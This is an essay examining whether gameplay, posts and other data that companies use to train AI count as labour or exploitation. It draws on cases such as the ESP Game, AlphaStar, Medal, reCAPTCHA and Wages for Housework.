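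Computers at the time were very bad at recognising what was in a picture, and paying people to describe millions of pictures would have been expensive. The ESP Game paired two strangers over the internet and showed both the same picture. They could not communicate and scored points only when they typed the same word. Since the picture was all they had in common, the obvious strategy was to describe it. If one player typed "grass" and then "dog", and the other typed "puppy" and then "dog", the game recorded "dog" as a label and moved on to another picture.

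The agreement checked quality, because two strangers were unlikely to type the same wrong word. Once players had agreed on "dog", the game could ban that word for later pairs, who had to find another, such as "leash". The picture's description gradually became fuller.

In its first four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels for about 294,000 pictures. A pair agreed on an average of 3.89 labels a minute. Von Ahn and his colleague Laura Dabbish used this rate to estimate how long 5,000 people, or 2,500 pairs, would need to label the roughly 425 million pictures then in Google's image search if they played around the clock:

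2,500 pairs × 3.89 labels a minute × 44,640 minutes = about 434 million labels in 31 days

That would be about one label per picture. The estimate assumes there are always enough players, but it shows why a search company was interested. Google licensed the idea in 2006 and ran its own version, Google Image Labeler, until 2011. Google told players their labels would improve its image search and rewarded them only with points.

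The ESP Game is a better example of playbour than *Counter-Strike* in one respect. Its designers directed what players produced by choosing the pictures, writing the rules and banning words they no longer needed, whereas Valve never directed modders in this way. Von Ahn and Dabbish said openly that they aimed to get people to do the work by appealing to their desire for entertainment. Von Ahn later helped create reCAPTCHA, which got similar help from people without entertaining them. The ESP Game's players had little use for the labels they produced, while a modder can enjoy the finished mod.

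### Play as training data

Developers later found that they could also use ordinary games, since the software can record what people do. The first well-known case was *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight each other. In 2017 its publisher, Blizzard, began releasing replays to researchers with the players' names removed. A replay lists every command the players gave, so a computer can rerun the match from the beginning.

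DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a program called AlphaStar on 971,000 replays from the top 22 per cent of players. AlphaStar first learned to imitate these players and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. The version that had only imitated people was already better than most players, so the replays accounted for a good deal of AlphaStar's skill.

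Players learned about the project from public announcements. They could choose whether to face AlphaStar when it played online, but the archived matches had already been played. DeepMind gained a celebrated research result and Blizzard publicity, but AlphaStar was never sold as a product. By 2026 it was mainly of historical interest.

Players of *Pokémon Go* visit real places to catch imaginary creatures. In 2020 the game's developer, Niantic, began inviting some of them to film statues and other landmarks from several angles with their phones. These scans were optional and earned players rewards in the game. Niantic told players that the scans would help it build three-dimensional maps for augmented reality, which places digital images over a view of the real world.

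In November 2024 Niantic announced that it was building a "large geospatial model", an AI system meant to understand physical places. It said it had scans of 10 million locations and was receiving about a million new scans a week. When the news alarmed players, the company explained that walking around with the game did not by itself train the model. In 2025 it sold its games to Scopely for $3.5 billion and kept the mapping technology in a new company, Niantic Spatial. Scopely was paying for popular games, so the price does not show what the scans were worth. By 2026 Niantic Spatial was working with Coco Robotics to help its delivery robots navigate pavements. A player who filmed a statue in 2021 knew about the maps but had little reason to expect a use in delivery robots.

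In February 2025 Microsoft presented Muse, a model that can generate short sequences of a video game along with the matching controller movements. Microsoft had trained it on recordings of *Bleeding Edge*, a team fighting game from one of its own studios, that amounted to more than seven years of continuous play. Players had agreed to the recording in the terms they accepted when they first logged in. They received nothing extra for it, and few can have expected their play to help produce such a model.

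Microsoft released the model for other researchers to study and described it as a tool for developers to try out ideas. Any profit would have to come later, from cheaper game development. For a related model that imitated the older game *Quake II*, Microsoft needed only about a week of play, which it got from professional testers. A small amount of planned, paid play could replace years of recordings that players had left behind.

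The largest commercial bet on recorded play is General Intuition, an American company that trains AI to act in games and in the physical world. It uses clips from Medal, an app that lets players save and share short videos of their best moments. OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for Medal in late 2024, but Medal's founder, Pim de Witte, refused, according to The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents*. De Witte started General Intuition instead. The company raised $134 million in October 2025, according to PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $134m to train AI agents using gameplay videos* (2025), and its early plans included software for search-and-rescue drones.

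Medal's users upload about two billion clips a year. Many game videos show only what a spectator would see, but Medal's clips come with a record of what the player did, so a model can learn which action a person took in a given situation. De Witte said in GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* that the company had transferred these skills to real robots sooner than it expected. By then Medal had more than 17 million monthly users and General Intuition had 25 employees. The investment, covered in The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (June 2026), valued the company at $2.3 billion. General Intuition had begun supplying its first business customers but had not yet made its model generally available.

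Medal's help page *Opt-Out of AI Training* explains that the company may use players' clips and the data attached to them for AI research while a particular setting is on, and how to turn it off. Twitch, Amazon's site for live game broadcasts, has a similar setting, and 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* reported that Twitch had switched it on for everyone by default. Malwarebytes' *Twitch wants your content for Amazon AI training* points out that a broadcaster's setting also applies to the messages viewers write in the chat, so viewers have even less say. When people have to find a setting to switch it off, leaving it on is weak evidence that they have agreed.

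General Intuition also pays some players, through its platform Nerve, to play particular games while software records the screen, the controls and sometimes the players' conversations. Under a draft of its *Nerve Privacy Policy* (2026), the company owns the recordings and keeps them indefinitely, even if the player closes the account. Claru's *Game Data Collector* (2026), a job advertisement from April, offered an hourly wage, apparently $15 to $25, for similar work.

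An equivalent for chatbots is Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed AI models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. Arena uses the votes to rank the models, much as chess organisations rank players by their results. It is much less of a game than *StarCraft*, but the guessing and the competition make it more entertaining than filling in a form.

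Visitors can use some of the best models for free. The site tells them that it may publish their conversations and share them with AI developers, who can use the questions and votes to improve their models. The project became a company in 2025 and began charging developers for evaluations. In January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. Its unpaid voters had made the same kind of comparisons that contract workers make for a wage when they help train a chatbot.

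### Is a recording of play like a mod?

Making a mod takes effort that playing the game does not. The maker has to design, write and test something, usually with other players in mind, and the result would be useful to those players even if no company profited from it. Modding is work by almost any definition, whether or not it is also labour in Marx's sense.

The people in Muse's recordings played *Bleeding Edge* as they would have if nobody had been recording, and Microsoft's software produced the data. Robinson's distinction between what users deliberately make and what software records about them applies here almost unchanged. A *StarCraft II* replay is similar, since the players were trying to win the match.

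Good recordings depend on skill, but skill does not turn a past game into work for whoever studies it later. DeepMind wanted replays from the top 22 per cent of players, who had practised for hundreds of hours, and it could not have written software to produce replays of that quality. But chess players have learned from published games for centuries, and the people who played those games were not working for them. The players DeepMind learned from may still have a claim to some of the money, though they would need a different argument for it.

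The paid players on Nerve are a harder case, because it seems odd to call the same activity a job for one person and mere play for another. But the paid players have given up some control. They play the games the company chooses, automated systems check their sessions, and they can lose their pay if they fail the checks. Someone playing the same game at home can switch to another or stop. Nerve's payments do show that a company will pay for recordings when it can't get the ones it wants for free, which gives unpaid players a reason to ask for money, even if what they do is not labour.

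Several of the other activities are closer to modding. A *Pokémon Go* player who walks around a statue with a phone held up has stopped playing for a few minutes to make something Niantic asked for. An Arena voter reads two answers and judges them, which takes less effort than making a mod but is just as deliberate. ESP Game players are harder to place, because describing the picture was both the game and the task. Whether they enjoyed it does not settle whether it was work, and whether enjoyment rules out exploitation is a separate question.

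A Medal clip is partly a recording and partly something the player made, by picking out a moment, saving it and sharing it, usually to amuse friends or show off. To that extent it resembles a small mod. But General Intuition mainly wants the record of the player's actions, which the player produced while trying to win.

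## Can unpaid work that people enjoy be exploited?

It is possible to think that a platform exploits its contributors without accepting Marx's theory of value. The argument has three premises:

1. Contributors produce something from which a company profits.
2. They receive too little of the proceeds.
3. They accept this because the company has more power than they do, or because they have no good alternative.

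If all three are true, the company exploits them, in the liberal sense of taking unfair advantage. The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that this can happen even when the other person agrees to a deal and gains from it. Suppose a motorist is stuck in a snowstorm, and the driver of the only tow truck for miles charges ten times the usual price. The motorist agrees to pay because the alternative is a night in a freezing car, but most people would still say the truck driver took unfair advantage. So a company cannot rebut the accusation just by pointing out that its users accepted its terms and are better off with the service.

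Enjoyment matters to the argument, although the premises do not mention it. It is part of what contributors receive, so they may be getting enough after all, and it gives them a reason to contribute that has nothing to do with being in a weak position. But enjoyment doesn't rule out exploitation. If an orchestra paid its violinists half the usual rate because they loved music and had nowhere else to play, it would be treating them unfairly, however much they enjoyed the concerts.

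### Is the benefit only a by-product?

One reply is that users talk to their friends because they like to, not to produce anything for the company, which finds a use for the data they leave behind. Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist, and Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist, compare this view of data to how people think of horse manure. A gardener may make good use of it, but nobody thinks the horse was working for the gardener.

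Kim and Vincent reject this view. Miller's *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts* reports that they regard clicks and scrolls as a "thin form of labor" because AI systems need the data. But the need for the data is not enough to make producing it labour, since a gardener may need manure just as badly.

The by-product reply, like Robinson's account of recorded data, fits people who only scroll better than it fits the bicycle mechanic, who set out to write a useful answer. The mechanic wasn't trying to earn advertising money for the forum, but few bakers care much about their employer's profit either, and they still make the bread deliberately.

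People can have a complaint about how a company profits from them even if they have done no work. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cancer cells from a patient, Henrietta Lacks, without asking her, and companies later made a great deal of money from products based on them. Growing a tumour isn't work, but many people thought the companies owed her family something, and one of them settled a lawsuit with her estate in 2023. Platform users, unlike Lacks, have at least accepted some terms. But her case shows that one can argue that platforms exploit users without claiming that scrolling is labour, as long as users supply something valuable.

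### What contributors get in return

Platforms give their users a free or cheap service, which may be a fair return. Economists estimate what such a service is worth by asking people how much money they would need to go without it. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues did this for ten digital products, with nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries. Fewer than a fifth would give up Facebook for a month in return for $5, but more than three-quarters would do so for $100, as Savchuk (2024) reported in *How Much Is Your Favorite Free App Worth to You?*

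The ten products together were worth $2.52 trillion a year to their users, or about 6 per cent of the countries' GDP, according to NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services*. Poorer people gained more relative to their income. Four of the eight authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. The sample consisted of Facebook users, so it left out people who had quit or never joined.

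Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the value of AI chatbots in a similar way. In March 2026 they made about 1,900 American users one hypothetical offer each, between $1 and $500, to give up all such tools for a month. From the share of people who refused at each price, they estimated that access was worth an average of $124.50 a month:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = about $172 billion a year

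The leading chatbot companies earned only about $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that the benefit to American users had risen to $183 billion by July 2026. The number of users had grown, while the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

However, the average is far above the typical value. In March, half of users would have given up chatbots for a month for about $11.50 or less, but a minority who valued them very highly pulled the average up. The true average could be even higher, because 12 per cent refused $500 and the calculation caps the value of each person's access at that amount. The offers were hypothetical, though, and people might choose differently if they were real.

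Even a valuable service is not necessarily pay, because pay normally depends on doing the work. America Online paid its volunteers in kind, with free accounts in return for regular shifts, but Facebook gives people the same account whether they post every day or never. Much of what people value on Facebook also comes from other users, such as their friends' photographs, so Facebook can hardly claim to have paid them with it.

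With chatbots, the people who benefit may not be the people who contributed. The mechanic whose forum answer helped to train a model might never use a chatbot, while someone who has never posted online gets the full benefit.

Free use of the service still counts as some compensation. It would be hard to call someone underpaid who spends hours a week on a free site and leaves an occasional comment. The case is less clear for a mechanic who has written 500 answers. Deciding whether the mechanic gets too little would also require knowing how much the answers add to the company's income, which these studies do not measure.

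Hesmondhalgh (2010), in *User-generated content, free labour and the cultural industries*, points to other rewards. Many people who built the early internet without pay believed they were helping others communicate. Some also learned skills that later earned them higher wages, which Hesmondhalgh calls "a kind of deferred wage". Shepherd (2013), in *Young Canadians' Apprenticeship Labour in User-Generated Content*, studied four people aged 20 to 24 in Montréal whose unpaid online work served as informal training for creative careers.

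A deferred wage counts as pay only if it arrives, and many contributors never receive one. An analyst quoted by Hong estimated that one in ten self-taught game modders who finish a mod is hired. If that is right, the other nine may have enjoyed the work and learned a lot, but they were not paid for it later.

Hesmondhalgh thinks unpaid internships are the clearest injustice of this kind in the media industries. Companies save far more on wages than they spend on training interns. Free labour holds down other staff's pay, and young people from wealthy families are much more likely to be able to afford months without an income. He suggests banning these internships or making companies pay into a fund for young people. An intern may enjoy the work as much as a blogger does, but often has to do it to get into the industry.

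### Can contributors refuse?

Fuchs and Sevignani thought that people who stay off social networks risk isolation. In *With or Without Marx?*, Fuchs compares internet users with slaves and people who do unpaid housework. A slave who stops working may be killed. Houseworkers stay partly because of violence and partly because of love. Users who leave a platform may lose contact with friends and damage their reputation. Despite these differences, Fuchs counts all three groups as exploited because other people take the results of their unpaid work.

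Hesmondhalgh thinks calling enjoyable unpaid work exploitation stretches the word too far. He doubts that anyone really believes people who type comments about television programmes are exploited in the same way as sweatshop workers. He uses three conditions for exploitation from the Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright. One class must be well off because another is deprived, the deprived class must lack access to important productive resources such as property, and the better-off class must take what the deprived class's labour produces.

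Facebook takes something from what its users do, and they do not own its servers. But it does not depend on them being poor. Advertisers pay more to reach people with money, so Facebook would gain if its users became richer. Under Wright's definition, Facebook therefore does not exploit most of its users, although many may be exploited in their jobs.

Mark Andrejevic, who had earlier said that nobody had properly defined exploitation for people without wages, tried to explain what compels people to do unpaid work online. He suggested that people with little control over their jobs look for some control online, and companies make money from what they do there. Hesmondhalgh calls this a stimulating idea but notes that Andrejevic does not explain how it works in practice. The idea also risks treating the desire to sing, write or talk to other people as merely a reaction to a bad job, when people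 with good jobs do these things too.

In *The Ideological Reproduction*, Briziarelli asks why people contribute without pay and finds some truth in several answers. Users enjoy belonging to a community, but they also need contacts and a good reputation, partly because employers look at job applicants' profiles. Some also believe that sharing things online helps build a freer, more democratic society. Briziarelli regards this hope as sincere, though it makes it easier to overlook who collects the money. This account is more plausible than one based only on fear or ignorance, but it doesn't show how many people feel unable to leave.

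Some of the best evidence on this comes from economists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

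They then described a larger study in which all the participants would deactivate their accounts together, provided two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. On average, TikTok users were willing to pay $24 for this to happen, and Instagram users $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid something to have everyone leave, including themselves.

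In the economists' model, the gap between the two answers is the cost of being left out while others stay. For TikTok, the figures fit together like this:

$55 needed to leave alone = −$24 value of TikTok compared with nobody having it + $79 cost of being left out

The same calculation gives $53 for Instagram. Students who wished the platforms did not exist most often said they still used them for fear of missing out. The researchers also asked about map apps, which people can give up without losing touch with anyone, and the average student wanted those to exist. The negative figures for TikTok and Instagram therefore probably do not reflect only a general dislike of technology companies.

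The results support Fuchs's claim about isolation, at least for some students. They also weaken the claim that users receive a generous payment in kind. A student who needs $55 to leave TikTok may be getting $55 worth of pleasure, or may mostly be avoiding the loss of contact with friends. Surveys that ask people how much they would need to be paid to leave while others stay cannot distinguish between the two. But only about half the students who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually unhappy with social media.

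A company can take unfair advantage of a situation it did not cause, as a tow truck driver can in a snowstorm. TikTok did not create the wish to be where one's friends are, but Bursztyn and his co-authors point out that technology companies have a reason to make being left out more unpleasant. The pressure is much weaker on a bicycle repair forum, where few friends would notice if the mechanic stopped answering questions.

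Hesmondhalgh's other main objection is that unpaid cultural activity is often good. Throughout history, unpaid people have made most music, stories and games. Millions of children practise instruments or football, and some later become skilled workers in the music and sports industries. Amateur coaches train many of these children because they enjoy it. Hesmondhalgh thinks that demanding wages for all of this would be a strange priority, and that it might turn activities people value for their own sake into things they do for money. He suspects critics would do better to challenge companies' claims to own what users make than to object to the lack of pay.

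This is a good answer to anyone who thinks unpaid work is always unfair. It is less effective against the argument in the three premises, which does not require that everyone receive a wage. If an investor bought a children's football club, raised the parents' fees and kept the profits, the coaches might still not want to be paid, but they could reasonably ask for lower fees, better pitches or a say in how the club is run.

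### Wages for Housework

Feminists in the 1970s argued that love and enjoyment can hide unfair treatment. Selma James, Mariarosa Dalla Costa, Silvia Federici and others started the International Wages for Housework Campaign in 1972. Federici's 1975 pamphlet *Wages Against Housework* opens with "They say it is love. We say it is unwaged work."

The campaign argued that employers need workers to arrive fed, rested and in clean clothes, and will one day need those workers' children to replace them. Women at home did most of the work that made this possible. Employers benefited from it but paid only the husband, so the wife depended on him for money.

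Federici then asked why women put up with this. A factory worker knew that the work was a job, and could bargain over the hours or go on strike. A housewife had learned since childhood that cooking, cleaning and comforting people were part of being a woman and the natural way to show love. If she complained, people thought she was a bad wife rather than a worker with a grievance. Federici thought that calling the work love was one of the main reasons it stayed unpaid.

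Her demand for a wage was meant to make people see housework as work, so that women could refuse some of it. She did not think a wage would make it satisfying. A woman might love her family and still object to doing all the washing, because her love would not show that the arrangement was fair.

In 2014 the American curator Laurel Ptak put online *Wages for Facebook*, a manifesto that rewrote Federici's pamphlet for social media, replacing love with friendship. On this view, people find it hard to see liking and commenting as work because they look like things a friend would do anyway, just as housework looked like something done out of love.

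Kylie Jarrett developed the comparison with housework in *Feminism, Labour and Digital Media: The Digital Housewife* (2016). She argued that theorists of immaterial labour had presented unpaid social and emotional work as new, although women had been doing it for centuries. Housework had always involved both sincere affection and economic usefulness, so it also helped her explain how an activity can be valuable to the person doing it and useful to a company at the same time. When someone comforts a friend on Facebook, the company cannot sell the comfort, which belongs to the friendship, but it can use data from the exchange to sell advertising.

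The comparison is a good warning against treating affection as proof of fairness, but it is less convincing as evidence that Facebook's users are in a housewife's position. Hesmondhalgh notes that feminists objected both to the lack of pay and to the expectation that women would do the work, which helped to keep them out of better jobs. Nobody assigns posting on Facebook to one sex in the same way, and it rarely prevents anyone from having a career. Housework is also necessary, since a baby will suffer if nobody feeds it, while most posts could go unwritten without harming anyone.

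The risks of leaving also differ. A wife with no income of her own could lose her home if she left, and some husbands were violent, while for most Facebook users the worst likely result of leaving is loneliness.

Unpaid activity is linked to profit more directly online than in housework. An employer gains only indirectly when someone washes a worker's shirt, whereas Facebook sells advertisements beside what its users write. Some online work also resembles care more closely than ordinary posting does. A volunteer who moderates a support group for suicidal people may find it very hard to stop, because members could come to harm. A company that relied on the volunteer's sense of duty to avoid hiring staff would be doing something close to what Federici described.

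A wage might not solve the problem in either case. The American activist Angela Davis pointed out in 1981 that many Black women had long received wages for housework, as cleaners and maids in other people's homes, and that this had not freed them. She thought society should take over much of the work instead.

### The Huffington Post bloggers

A court considered some of these questions when *Huffington Post* bloggers sued over the site's sale to AOL. Jonathan Tasini, a union organiser who had written more than 200 unpaid posts for the site, brought the case on behalf of an estimated 9,000 bloggers. In 2001 he had been the lead plaintiff when freelance journalists won a US Supreme Court case against newspapers that had sold their articles to electronic databases without permission. The bloggers had a weaker case because they had given the *Huffington Post* permission to publish their work.

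The $105 million they wanted was a third of the purchase price, or about $11,700 each if shared equally. Their main claim was for unjust enrichment, which under New York law meant showing that the company had benefited at their expense and that fairness required it to pay them back. They also complained that the company hadn't told them how many people read each post, so they could not judge how much publicity they were getting.

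In March 2012 Judge John Koeltl dismissed the case. He reasoned that even if the posts had helped make the site valuable, the bloggers had never expected money for them and had repeatedly agreed to the same bargain with "eyes wide open". The site had offered them publicity in return for their writing, and they had received it. An appeals court upheld the decision later that year.

Knowing the terms mattered more in the bloggers' case than in the dispute over AOL's chat hosts, because minimum wage law can protect people who agreed to work for nothing, and the bloggers were not claiming wages. They wanted a court to improve a bargain after it had turned out well for the other side. If the site had gone bankrupt, its investors would have lost their money, and nobody would have expected the bloggers to share the loss.

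The ruling does not settle whether the site exploited the bloggers. The motorist in the snowstorm also knew the price and agreed to it, but had no other way home. Tasini could have started his own blog or written for another publication. Most of the bloggers therefore could not easily claim that they accepted bad terms because they had no choice. Their complaint that they received too little was more reasonable, since the site's owners made a fortune from a business the bloggers had helped to build. But unless the site took advantage of some weakness, this looks more like a bad bargain than exploitation.

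### A user's relation to data

In *Is Data Labor?* (2025), the philosopher Julian Jonker instead asks what relation people have to the data that platforms collect about them. If data is an ordinary commodity like oil, it has no special connection to the person it came from. If it is a form of capital, users are like investors and should get a return. If it is labour, they may need the kinds of protection that workers have. Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, who want companies to pay people for data, prefer this last view.

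Jonker first tests it against what people ordinarily mean by work. He imagines an investment analyst, Joti, who is relaxing with the game *Call of Duty* when her spouse calls her to dinner. If she says she is busy, her spouse can fairly reply that she is only playing a game. Johan, a professional player, is practising the same manoeuvre when his spouse calls. His spouse may complain that he works too late, but cannot sensibly say that he isn't busy. For Jonker, the difference is that people give work special priority. They also think it usually takes effort and deserves thanks or pay.

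Most data does not pass this test. A professor who looks something up for a research paper is working for the university. The search also gives the search company useful data, but few people would say the professor is working for the company as well. Jonker thinks this explains why many people find the idea of data as labour absurd, but he does not think it settles how governments should regulate data.

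He then explains why labour has its own laws. Nearly everyone needs to sell their labour to have a steady income, and an employer can usually replace one worker more easily than the worker can find another job. An employment contract also cannot list every task in advance, so employers have much open-ended power. Labour laws limit that power or let workers bargain collectively.

Jonker finds a similar pattern online. Nearly everyone who uses the internet gives data to platforms. One person's data makes almost no difference to a large company, so threatening to leave has no effect. Platforms also keep the right to find new uses for the data later, as users discovered when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook data collected for academic research. He thinks more competition would not solve the problem, because even a smaller platform could ignore one user. He concludes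 that data should be regulated somewhat like labour, whether or not producing it feels like work.

Jonker also considers the comparison between users and shareholders. Both often do not know what a company is doing with what they have given it. Laws that protect shareholders deal with this partly by making companies disclose more. But Jonker doubts that disclosure would help users much, because people who understand a platform's terms still cannot change them.

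His argument explains why users have little say, but similar problems arise outside employment. Nearly everyone needs a bank account, no single customer matters much to a large bank, and the bank can change many of its terms. Depositors also supply the money that the bank lends at a profit. Governments protect them through banking and consumer law, without treating them as workers. Kim and Vincent's argument is more compatible with this approach. According to the summary published by The Living Library, they prioritise the fairness of a platform's terms over who owns the data, and draw on the law of unconscionable contracts, which lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms.

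Weak bargaining power also does not show that users get too little. If one person's data is worth almost nothing to a company, a fair payment for it may be almost nothing too. Jonker does not claim otherwise, and he describes the Marxist charge of exploitation as stronger than his own. His argument mainly supports the premise about unequal power, and it applies even to people who enjoy using a platform.

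### A Wikipedia editor and an unpaid blogger

Suppose one person spends an evening improving the Wikipedia article on bicycle brakes, while another spends an evening writing about the same subject for a commercial site that its owners later sell for millions. Both enjoy the work and deliberately make something useful, and neither is paid.

Wikipedia belongs to the Wikimedia Foundation, a charity without shareholders. The site carries no advertising, and its licence lets anyone copy the articles, even to make money. Search engines and AI companies profit from them, so the editors' work also earns money for others. But the editors agreed to a licence that allows this, and everyone else can use the articles on the same terms. Hesmondhalgh suggests that governments and businesses might help fund the work through taxation, since they rely on it so much. This would support useful work without implying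 that the foundation exploits its editors.

Wikipedia's editors can also leave and copy its articles to a new site. Many of the Spanish edition's editors did this in 2002, partly because they feared the edition would carry advertisements. The threat of more departures gave the remaining volunteers some power over decisions about advertising. A blogger on a commercial site may be able to republish old posts elsewhere, but cannot take the site's readers or name.

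The blogger therefore has more reason to complain when the owners sell, though the strength of the complaint depends on the blogger's circumstances. A well-known author who wrote a few posts to advertise a book probably got a fair exchange. A young journalist who wrote for free every week for two years, because editors would not hire anyone without published work, was in much the same position as an unpaid intern.

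## Is the material that trains generative models a product of labour?

A blogger who writes a post for a commercial site at least knows who owns the site. An AI company may train a model on that post years later without ever having dealt with the blogger.

The company also uses the post differently. A forum funded by advertising sells the attention of people who read the bicycle mechanic's answer, and the advertiser hardly cares what the answer says. A model developer uses the text itself, which is just as useful for training if only three people ever opened the page, so Smythe's account of media companies selling audiences does not apply.

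The mechanic and the forum benefit when a good answer attracts readers, but a chatbot may compete with both. A cyclist who gets the same advice from the chatbot has less reason to visit the forum or the mechanic's repair shop. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, the number of new questions fell steeply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although it was already declining.

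Each item also matters very little alone. Suppose the mechanic's answer is 200 words long and the training text contains ten trillion:

200 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = one part in 50 billion

Nobody would notice if the developer left the answer out of the training data, but a model trained without anything ever written about bicycles would be no use to a cyclist.

### Unwitting labourers

Fabio Morreale and co-authors think training AI involves its own kind of exploitation. They use the term "unwitting labourers" for people whose everyday online activities produce training data without their knowledge. Their four cases are reCAPTCHA, music recommendations, generated content and spam filters.

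Luis von Ahn, who had designed the ESP Game, launched reCAPTCHA with colleagues in 2007. Websites already required visitors to type distorted letters that people could read but software could not. Libraries were scanning old books, and the software that converted the scans to text had trouble with faded words. reCAPTCHA showed each visitor two words. The correct text of one was already on record, and a visitor who typed it correctly was probably human. The scanning software had failed to read the other, and the visitor's answer counted as a vote on the correct reading. Visitors could not tell which word was the test, so they had to type both properly.

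People deciphered about 440 million words in the first year. Von Ahn and his colleagues assumed that a book has 100,000 words and that the software struggles with a quarter of them:

440 million words ÷ 25,000 words per book = 17,600 books

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and used it on Google Books and the archive of the *New York Times*. It later replaced the words with photographs and asked people to pick out objects such as traffic lights, which helped train image recognition.

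This is the strongest of the four cases. Google set a task, checked the result and got something useful, while the visitor had no interest in what the second word said. Visitors had to complete the task to enter the site, so they did not do it willingly, and it falls outside Terranova's definition of free labour. They did benefit from websites with less spam, and the task was short. Someone who solved ten puzzles a week at ten seconds each would spend about an hour and a half on them in a year. The grievance is therefore small, but the activity is still work.

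In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google* (2016), a federal court in California rejected a claim that Google had obtained this work without telling people what it was for. The court accepted that Google had profited but saw no real loss to users, because no reasonable consumer would expect to be paid. Morreale and co-authors object that people do not expect payment because nobody has ever paid them. Federici made a similar point about housework. Their objection is a good argument against using people's expectations as a test of fairness, but it does not show that people deserve a wage for a few seconds of typing.

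In the other cases, people mostly act for their own purposes. Spotify learns which songs go together from the playlists its users make. It also owns The Echo Nest, a company whose software scans music blogs and reviews. If enough writers call a band "jangle pop", the software learns to apply that label too. When someone marks an e-mail as spam, the filter gains another labelled example.

Content generation is the closest of the four to the mechanic's situation. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, used public code to train Copilot, a program that writes code. When early users asked Copilot to complete the "about me" section of a website, it repeatedly gave them links to the profiles of one software engineer, David Celis. Celis had presumably published his own page to tell people about himself, and nobody had asked whether it could be used to train Copilot.

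Morreale and co-authors find that in all these cases people do not know about the use, have not properly agreed to it, receive no wage for it, and were trying to do something else. America Online's chat hosts, by contrast, knew that the company wanted them to host chats.

These features describe how a company treats people, but they do not show that the people are working. If a store secretly films a shopper to study how customers move around, the shopper may fit all four descriptions and have good reason to be angry, but has only been shopping. The category also depends oddly on what people know. Someone who finds out how spam filters are trained is no longer unwitting, but still clicks the same button for the same reason.

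### Li and colleagues' definition

*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labour as activities that "produce digital records useful for capital generation". An activity qualifies if it creates or improves data and that data helps someone to generate capital. It can be paid or unpaid, and the person may or may not know they are doing it. The definition covers labelling images on Mechanical Turk, posting on Reddit, and driving with a phone that sends location data to a navigation app.

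The purpose of the definition is practical. Li and colleagues want to find out where people who produce data could gain some power over the companies that use it, and they ask six questions about each activity:

- Do people know that a company is capturing what they do?
- Do they know what it will use the data for?
- Does the activity involve working with others?
- Is the resulting data open to everyone?
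- Could someone else easily supply it?
- Is the activity part of how they earn a living?

The mechanic knew that the forum would keep the answer but not that AI companies would train models on it. Other members probably added to the discussion, and any competent mechanic could have written something similar. The text was open to anyone, so deleting it now would not remove the copies AI companies already have. The mechanic repairs bicycles for a living and doesn't write forum posts as a job, but a chatbot that explains repairs could take away customers.

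Li and colleagues also consider how long data stays useful. A traffic app needs new information every day, so its users could damage it quickly by switching it off. Advice about a creaking crank may be good for decades, and the AI company would keep what it already had if the mechanic stopped posting tomorrow.

These distinctions are more useful than the definition, which is too broad. A person who wears a sleep-tracking watch to bed produces digital records that can help the manufacturer improve the product, so under this definition sleeping is data labour if it counts as an activity. Smythe's idea of a 24-hour working day was too broad in the same way.

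If Li and colleagues only want a label for people who might act together, a broad one suits that aim, but "data producers", which they also use, would do just as well. In *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023), a summary for general readers, they write that hundreds of millions of people "effectively have uncompensated side gigs" producing content for AI models. That goes further than the definition supports, since a person who takes a gig has agreed to do a job.

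### Pasquinelli's labour theory of AI

Another argument for the framing starts from how people invent machines. In *The Eye of the Master*, a social history of AI, Pasquinelli describes AI as the automation of labour "at the highest degree, not intelligence per se".

Matteo Pasquinelli, an Italian philosopher, starts from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed early computing machines. Babbage observed that dividing a job into simple steps helps manufacturers think of tools that could do them. Babbage's own work followed this pattern. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and dozens of clerks only added and subtracted. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the clerks' part, so the machine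 imitated a way of organising work that already existed.

In *The Automation of General Intelligence*, the book's concluding chapter, Pasquinelli (2023) extends this theory to neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network in the 1950s, borrowed statistical methods that psychologists used to compare people's performance in mental tests. In Pasquinelli's view, modern AI therefore grew out of tools for measuring and ranking people, including workers.

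A loom reproduces the way one job is organised, and engineers have to design a new machine for each different job. The same procedure for training a large model can find the patterns in translation, programming and bicycle repair, given enough examples of each. Pasquinelli calls this "the automation of automation".

His theory explains why so many people's writing is useful and why one model can do so many jobs. It does not show that those people work for AI companies, because imitating someone's work is different from having that person work for you, even if they later lose their job to the imitation. Babbage's machine was meant to do what de Prony's clerks had done, but the clerks did not work for Babbage.

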